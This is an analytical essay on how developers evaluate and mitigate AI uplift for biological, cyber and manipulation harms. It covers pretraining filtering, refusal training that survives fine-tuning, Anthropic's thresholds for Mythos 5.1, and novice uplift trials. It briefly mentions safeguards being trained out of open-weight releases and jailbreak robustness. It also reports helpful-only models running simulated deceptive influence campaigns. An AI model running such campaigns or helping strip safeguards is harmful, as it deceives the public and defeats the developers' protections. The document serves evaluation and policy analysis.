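The timing of the measures mattered most after the researchers had trained the finished models further on school mathematics. Such harmless training can weaken refusals. With ordinary generation, the models that had started the measures after about 20% of pretraining held up best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of pretraining worked better, perhaps because the model then has longer to learn what the marker means. Against optimised jailbreaks, starting after 20% or 60% helped a lot with SafeBeam but made no noticeable difference without it.

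The measures did little harm to ordinary use. With ordinary generation, models that started the measures at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to answer benign requests than those that started later or never. With SafeBeam, models that started early refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of their answers were helpful. Average scores on seven general tests were 37.2% for models that started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% for models that never got the measures. The models are small and their scores are low, so differences of a point or so mean very little.

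Starting earlier also means using more safety text in total, so the effects of timing and quantity are partly confounded. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

The study's bigger limitation for an open-weight release is that rewriting harmful text deliberately keeps the facts. These measures may make refusal last longer, but they aren't designed to lower the model's ability. The further training in the study was on harmless mathematics, and someone trying to remove the refusals would presumably weaken them much more. A developer could combine the approaches by deleting the rare facts that matter most for a weapon and rewriting the rest.

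### Who bears the cost

Filtering affects everyone who uses the model. Anthropic can relax a classifier for a vetted biologist and leave it on for everyone else, but nobody can switch on knowledge that a model never learned. A virologist using a filtered model to plan vaccine work finds the same gaps in its knowledge as someone planning an attack.

A simple filter, such as a word list, also removes a lot of harmless text. In the final phase of training in *Deep Ignorance*, the classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, and their finding that nothing else got worse applies to abilities outside biology. Casper and colleagues note that the effects of bad filtering may show up only at the end of a long training run. Fixing them could mean training the model again.

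Moonshot reduced a cybersecurity skill that defenders use to check whether a flaw is serious, so the loss directly affects them. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old code that gets little attention. If that is right, the cut made K3.1 Pro somewhat less useful for one of the company's stated reasons for releasing it.

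For closed models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to a database of the material filtered out of training and withhold it from everyone else. Their open-book test showed that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies, so a vetted biologist with access to the database would lose much less. This restriction doesn't work for an open-weight model, since anyone can attach whatever documents they like.

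Supporters of filtering for open-weight models mostly accept these drawbacks because they see few alternatives. Outside filters and monitoring stop applying once someone downloads the model, and people have already published thousands of versions with the safeguards trained out. Missing knowledge may be the only protection left. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training on enough data can undo any safeguard, including this one, so the realistic goal is to make that training onerous.

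This reply is much stronger for biology than for hacking. Some dangerous biological knowledge is specialised enough to remove, relatively few people need it for legitimate work, and an attacker who wants to restore it has to find and sort the right literature first. In hacking, Moonshot's cut left most of the skill in place, and an attacker who wants a little more can download DeepSeek's model. Filtering from the start of pretraining might work better, but the 48-point gain without security material suggests that a developer would also have to give up some general coding ability, which is much of what people want from these models.

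## From test scores to real harm

Developers filter data and train refusals to prevent harm, but the tests described so far mostly measure what a model can write or do on a computer. Even if a model answers every question about a weapon, no one is hurt unless a person acts on the answers. That person has to want to cause harm, obtain materials and equipment, have the practical skill to use them, persist long enough, and notice when the model is wrong. A model can write a plan in minutes, but it can't practise laboratory work for them, and a good score on written questions doesn't show whether they could get the supplies.

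### How the obstacles combine

Suppose N people attempt a harmful project. Let p be the share who arrive at a workable plan, q the share of those planners who obtain the materials, and k the share of those who then manage the practical work. The expected number of successes is

H = N × p × q × k

As a made-up example, suppose 100 people try, 20% get a workable plan, 25% of those obtain the materials, and 10% of those manage the practical work. H is then 0.5. If a model raises the share with a workable plan to 80%, H rises to 2. The practical obstacles keep both values of H low, but H still quadruples.

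This assumes that the 60 people who needed the model to make a plan are as good in the laboratory as the 20 who didn't, and they probably aren't. If only 2% of the newcomers who reach the laboratory stage can do the practical work, H rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so a fourfold improvement in planning increases successes by just 60%.

Noticing errors matters because long projects involve many decisions. Suppose a project takes 20 decisions, the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the project. Using the same model, with the same test score, an expert who catches 90% of the errors succeeds about 90% of the time, while a novice who catches 30% succeeds about 49% of the time.

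Attacks on computers involve fewer physical steps than biological attacks. An attacker needs little more than a computer and a network connection, and can usually test an exploit by running it. A high cyber score is therefore closer to real harm than an equally high biology score, although the attacker still has to choose a target, get past defences that some tests leave out, and avoid detection.

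### The thresholds developers use

Developers set thresholds, levels of ability at which they consider stronger protections necessary. Anthropic has two for each of these fields:

| Field | Lower level | Higher level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use potentially catastrophic weapons | CB-2: can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need in order to develop a new weapon | Treated as CB-1, judged below CB-2 |
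| Cyber operations | Tier 1: gives meaningful technical help with known methods of attack, but large operations still depend on people | Tier 2: runs operations entirely by itself, develops new offensive capabilities, and adapts to keep its foothold | Tier 1, getting closer to Tier 2 |
| Manipulation | Tier 1: automates more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign | Tier 2: runs deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, wins people's trust and changes their beliefs without their awareness | Tier 2 inconclusive |

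The two biological thresholds concern different users as well as different weapons. CB-1 covers someone with modest training, who will miss many of the model's errors. CB-2 covers a team that already has money, staff and laboratories but lacks one rare kind of expert. Practical obstacles are a strong reason to doubt that a high score means danger for CB-1, but a much weaker one for CB-2. OpenAI's High level in biology, which is at issue in the gpt-oss study, resembles CB-1.

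Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has reached CB-1. As a precaution, it treated earlier models as if they had, and it does the same for Mythos 5.1 because that model is generally more capable. The company relies on classifiers, access controls, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model's parameters. It considers the remaining catastrophic risk low but "still not negligible".

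In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 because it had not yet seen novel offensive capability, even though the model completes more and more tasks autonomously. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, and the near-perfect Firefox score is compatible with either tier. All four capability tests Anthropic reports are about finding or exploiting flaws, which is only part of an operation. In several of them, the model also starts with a known flaw, so it has less opportunity to show that it can develop something new.

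Placing a model at the wrong level would matter less for the general public than it might seem, because Anthropic has applied stronger safeguards than it did to weaker models at the same levels. It expanded the biology safeguards on Mythos 5 and 5.1 without declaring either model CB-2, and it blocks potentially harmful offensive cyber work on Fable 5.1 even though the model is in Tier 1. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes in its August risk report, so an older model described as "below the threshold" may have been judged against a different one.

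### Biology scores and expert ratings

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 mark. It also scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic thinks these results support its view that the model may have reached CB-1.

The virology test no longer distinguishes recent models well. Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55, but with an older version of the testing software, Opus 5 led 0.59 to 0.56. Changing the software moved the scores about as much as changing the model did. Since all three models score far above the expert average, a slightly higher or lower score for the next model will be weak evidence of how dangerous it is.

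In another automated test, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten targets, short of even the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. Anthropic increasingly doubts that a good score on this test means a design would work biologically, so it plans to drop the test. The grading can reject valid approaches and pass ones that would fail.

Anthropic's automated tests for the higher threshold use harmless problems. On one, a general exercise in predicting and designing biological sequences, Mythos 5.1 outperformed three quarters of 57 skilled people in design and 90% of them in prediction. On the other, Mythos 5.1 used its own knowledge and reasoning and did better than a simple application of a specialised biology model. Judged by automated tests alone, Mythos 5.1 would be a strong candidate for CB-2, but Anthropic regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient and gives more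 weight to what happens when people work with the model.

Experts, who mostly worked with the helpful-only version, rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biology experts' median was 2, meaning the model gave specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it a 0. No expert in Anthropic's tests has yet given any model a 4, which is roughly the level needed to replace a world-leading specialist.

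The experts mainly criticised the model's originality and judgement. It reliably recombined published knowledge but rarely proposed anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to settle on the same design however they prompted it. It overlooked how errors compound over a long programme, gave estimates without stating their uncertainty, and wrote plans that ignored stated limits on space and staff. It almost never invented a citation, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's conclusions, which a reader without the background would be unlikely to notice.

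Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while those who didn't tended to carry them into later steps, like the expert and the novice in the 20-decision example. Better prompting and software helped somewhat, but Anthropic says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even with persistent effort.

The results of the crop-protection exercise are less reassuring. Biologists with doctorates, working with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to write their plans. Two of the five teams included experts in plant disease, and the other three had general microbiologists. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one expert team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

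The generalists came close to doing what CB-2 describes, using a model to make up for missing expertise. But the exercise ended with a written plan that nobody had to carry out. Every team also had the model, so the scores can't show how much it contributed.

### Who checks the verdict

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November, and the main weaknesses remained. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new system card's description of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only superficially relevant work or overrating the novelty of small changes. In a similar planning exercise, no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

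Other figures had risen. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. With eight-hour days, that is about seven times as long as the 16-hour exercise. (Graders were guessing at how long other people would need, so the ratio is very approximate.)

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is below CB-2 but wants to know what result would have put it above. He doubts that this method will predict when someone will work out how to get around the models' failings. His concern is reasonable because modest improvements can add up, as they do with open-weight releases, and nobody has expressed this limit as a number.

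*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises how the company reached it. The decision depends mostly on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom rated the model's help with chemistry. With so few raters, one different opinion could change the results, as the chemistry ratings of 3, 3 and 0 suggest.

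The reviewers also suspect that Anthropic didn't get the model's best work on the sequence design task. They estimate that the human participants had between 2 and 10 times the model's resources, measured by cost. Anthropic's data give this some support, since Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when the company allowed more time, twice as much text and access to eight earlier attempts by another model. The earlier attempts may account for much of that gain. The model had already passed this test, so a higher score would hardly have changed the verdict. Weak elicitation would matter more in the sessions with experts, which determined the verdict. Anthropic says that even experienced researchers find it hard to get the most out of these models.

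The reviewers' most serious objection is that Anthropic has disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological conclusions, although it let outsiders test a near-final model for some other risks. An assessor with access to the unpublished ratings could check whether the experts' comments support those conclusions.

### The influence-campaign test

Saturation occurs when models score so close to the maximum that a test can no longer separate them. It affected Anthropic's judgement most directly in its simulated influence campaigns. Models had to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a political candidate in one scenario and inflame divisions between social groups in the other. Each model ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. The table gives the helpful-only versions' median scores, out of 32, at the hardest level.

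| Model | Turnout scenario | Division scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The fully trained models refused to take part, which has no bearing on which tier their ability belongs in.

Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company called the result inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test appears saturated, since even a much better model could gain only 2.5 points on one scenario and 3.5 on the other. Second, the campaigns targeted copies of Claude playing social media users. Tier 2 requires that real people come to trust the model and that changes in their beliefs last, and a simulation can't establish either.

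The test had no human targets, which is a good reason not to declare that the model has reached Tier 2. Simulated voters might be much easier to persuade than real ones, or might react to different things. But a saturated score shouldn't be reassuring, because a model that reaches the top of a scale may be more capable than the scale can measure. If a test can't rule out a dangerous ability, the cautious response is to prepare as though the model has it until a better test shows otherwise. Anthropic says it is strengthening its protections while it develops a more realistic test.

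In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic judged the helpful-only version of the model to be well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation. Yet Opus 5 trails Mythos 5.1 by only 2.5 points in the division scenario. Either Anthropic based its judgments mostly on the turnout scenario, or a small difference near the top of the scale separates "well below" from "inconclusive".

### Trials that measure uplift

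Uplift is how much better a person does with a model than with the other resources available. Measuring it requires a comparison group, and random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was better to begin with. Two studies from 2026 compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet, and got very different results.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus, using a harmless one. The models ran without safety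 classifiers, so outside filters can't explain a weak result, although the models presumably still had their refusal training.

Four people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five without them (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%, and was statistically significant.

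The trial can't rule out a substantial effect, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

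In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks, all done on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no language models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison may favor the novices.

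The design is weaker than a full randomised trial. Ten participants without a science background did many tasks each, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, mostly did one long task each under one condition, which the researchers assigned at random. Everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online. These problems might have inflated the fourfold effect, but they are unlikely to have produced all of it.

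| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per task |
| Comparison | Internet only | Internet only |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with models |

The difference in tasks explains the gap better than the choice of models, since both studies used the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The computer study required only a correct answer, while participants in the laboratory also had to put it into practice, and those with the internet alone had eight weeks and unlimited attempts to find it themselves. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't.

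The models also made mistakes that novices couldn't correct. In the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first supply requests sooner than people without them, but those requests were correct about equally often. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

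### Whether scores overstate or understate the danger

The laboratory trial is the best evidence that scores overstate the danger. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Mythos 5.1 later scored 0.58. In the trial, models of about that generation did not clearly increase how many novices finished the laboratory work. The trial also left out some of the hardest parts of a real project, because the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did the steps as separate tasks and did not have to combine them into one process.

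But the same studies suggest that people could have used the models better. In the computer study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so some participants would have done better to copy the model's answer. On one set of tasks, the researchers counted the models' refusals as zeros, which could only have lowered the models' scores. In the laboratory study, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People may learn to use models better, and better software could do some of the prompting for them, so the same model could provide more uplift next year.

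Elicitation may not fully explain the result, because people who used the models more in the laboratory weren't noticeably more successful at growing cells. The bigger reason for caution is that the trial used models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial is strong evidence that a high score on written questions needn't lead to practical success, but it doesn't show how much a novice would gain from Mythos 5.2.

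It is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording does not establish that they wanted a weapon. But a trained scientist already has much of the practical skill the novices lacked and is better able to notice a wrong answer. The experts' median rating of 2 (meaningful time saved) is therefore more relevant to such a person than the novices' 5.2%.

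Records of real misuse are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations, influence operations and biological misuse. All but one of the cases involved only its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable's filters may partly explain this, but Fable 5 was available for only a small part of that period. The company can also count only the misuse it notices. Still, the cases show that people with bad intentions use these models, so that step in the chain is not purely hypothetical.

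Test scores therefore probably overstate what a novice could achieve in a laboratory, and the overstatement is likely to be smaller for experts. It is also likely to be smaller in cybersecurity, where an attacker can test a model's work immediately. Saturated tests can't show whether the overstatement for novices is shrinking as models improve. Another laboratory trial with a current model could, but if 6.6% of people succeed without a model, it would need about 250 or more people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is over three times as many as Hong and colleagues had.
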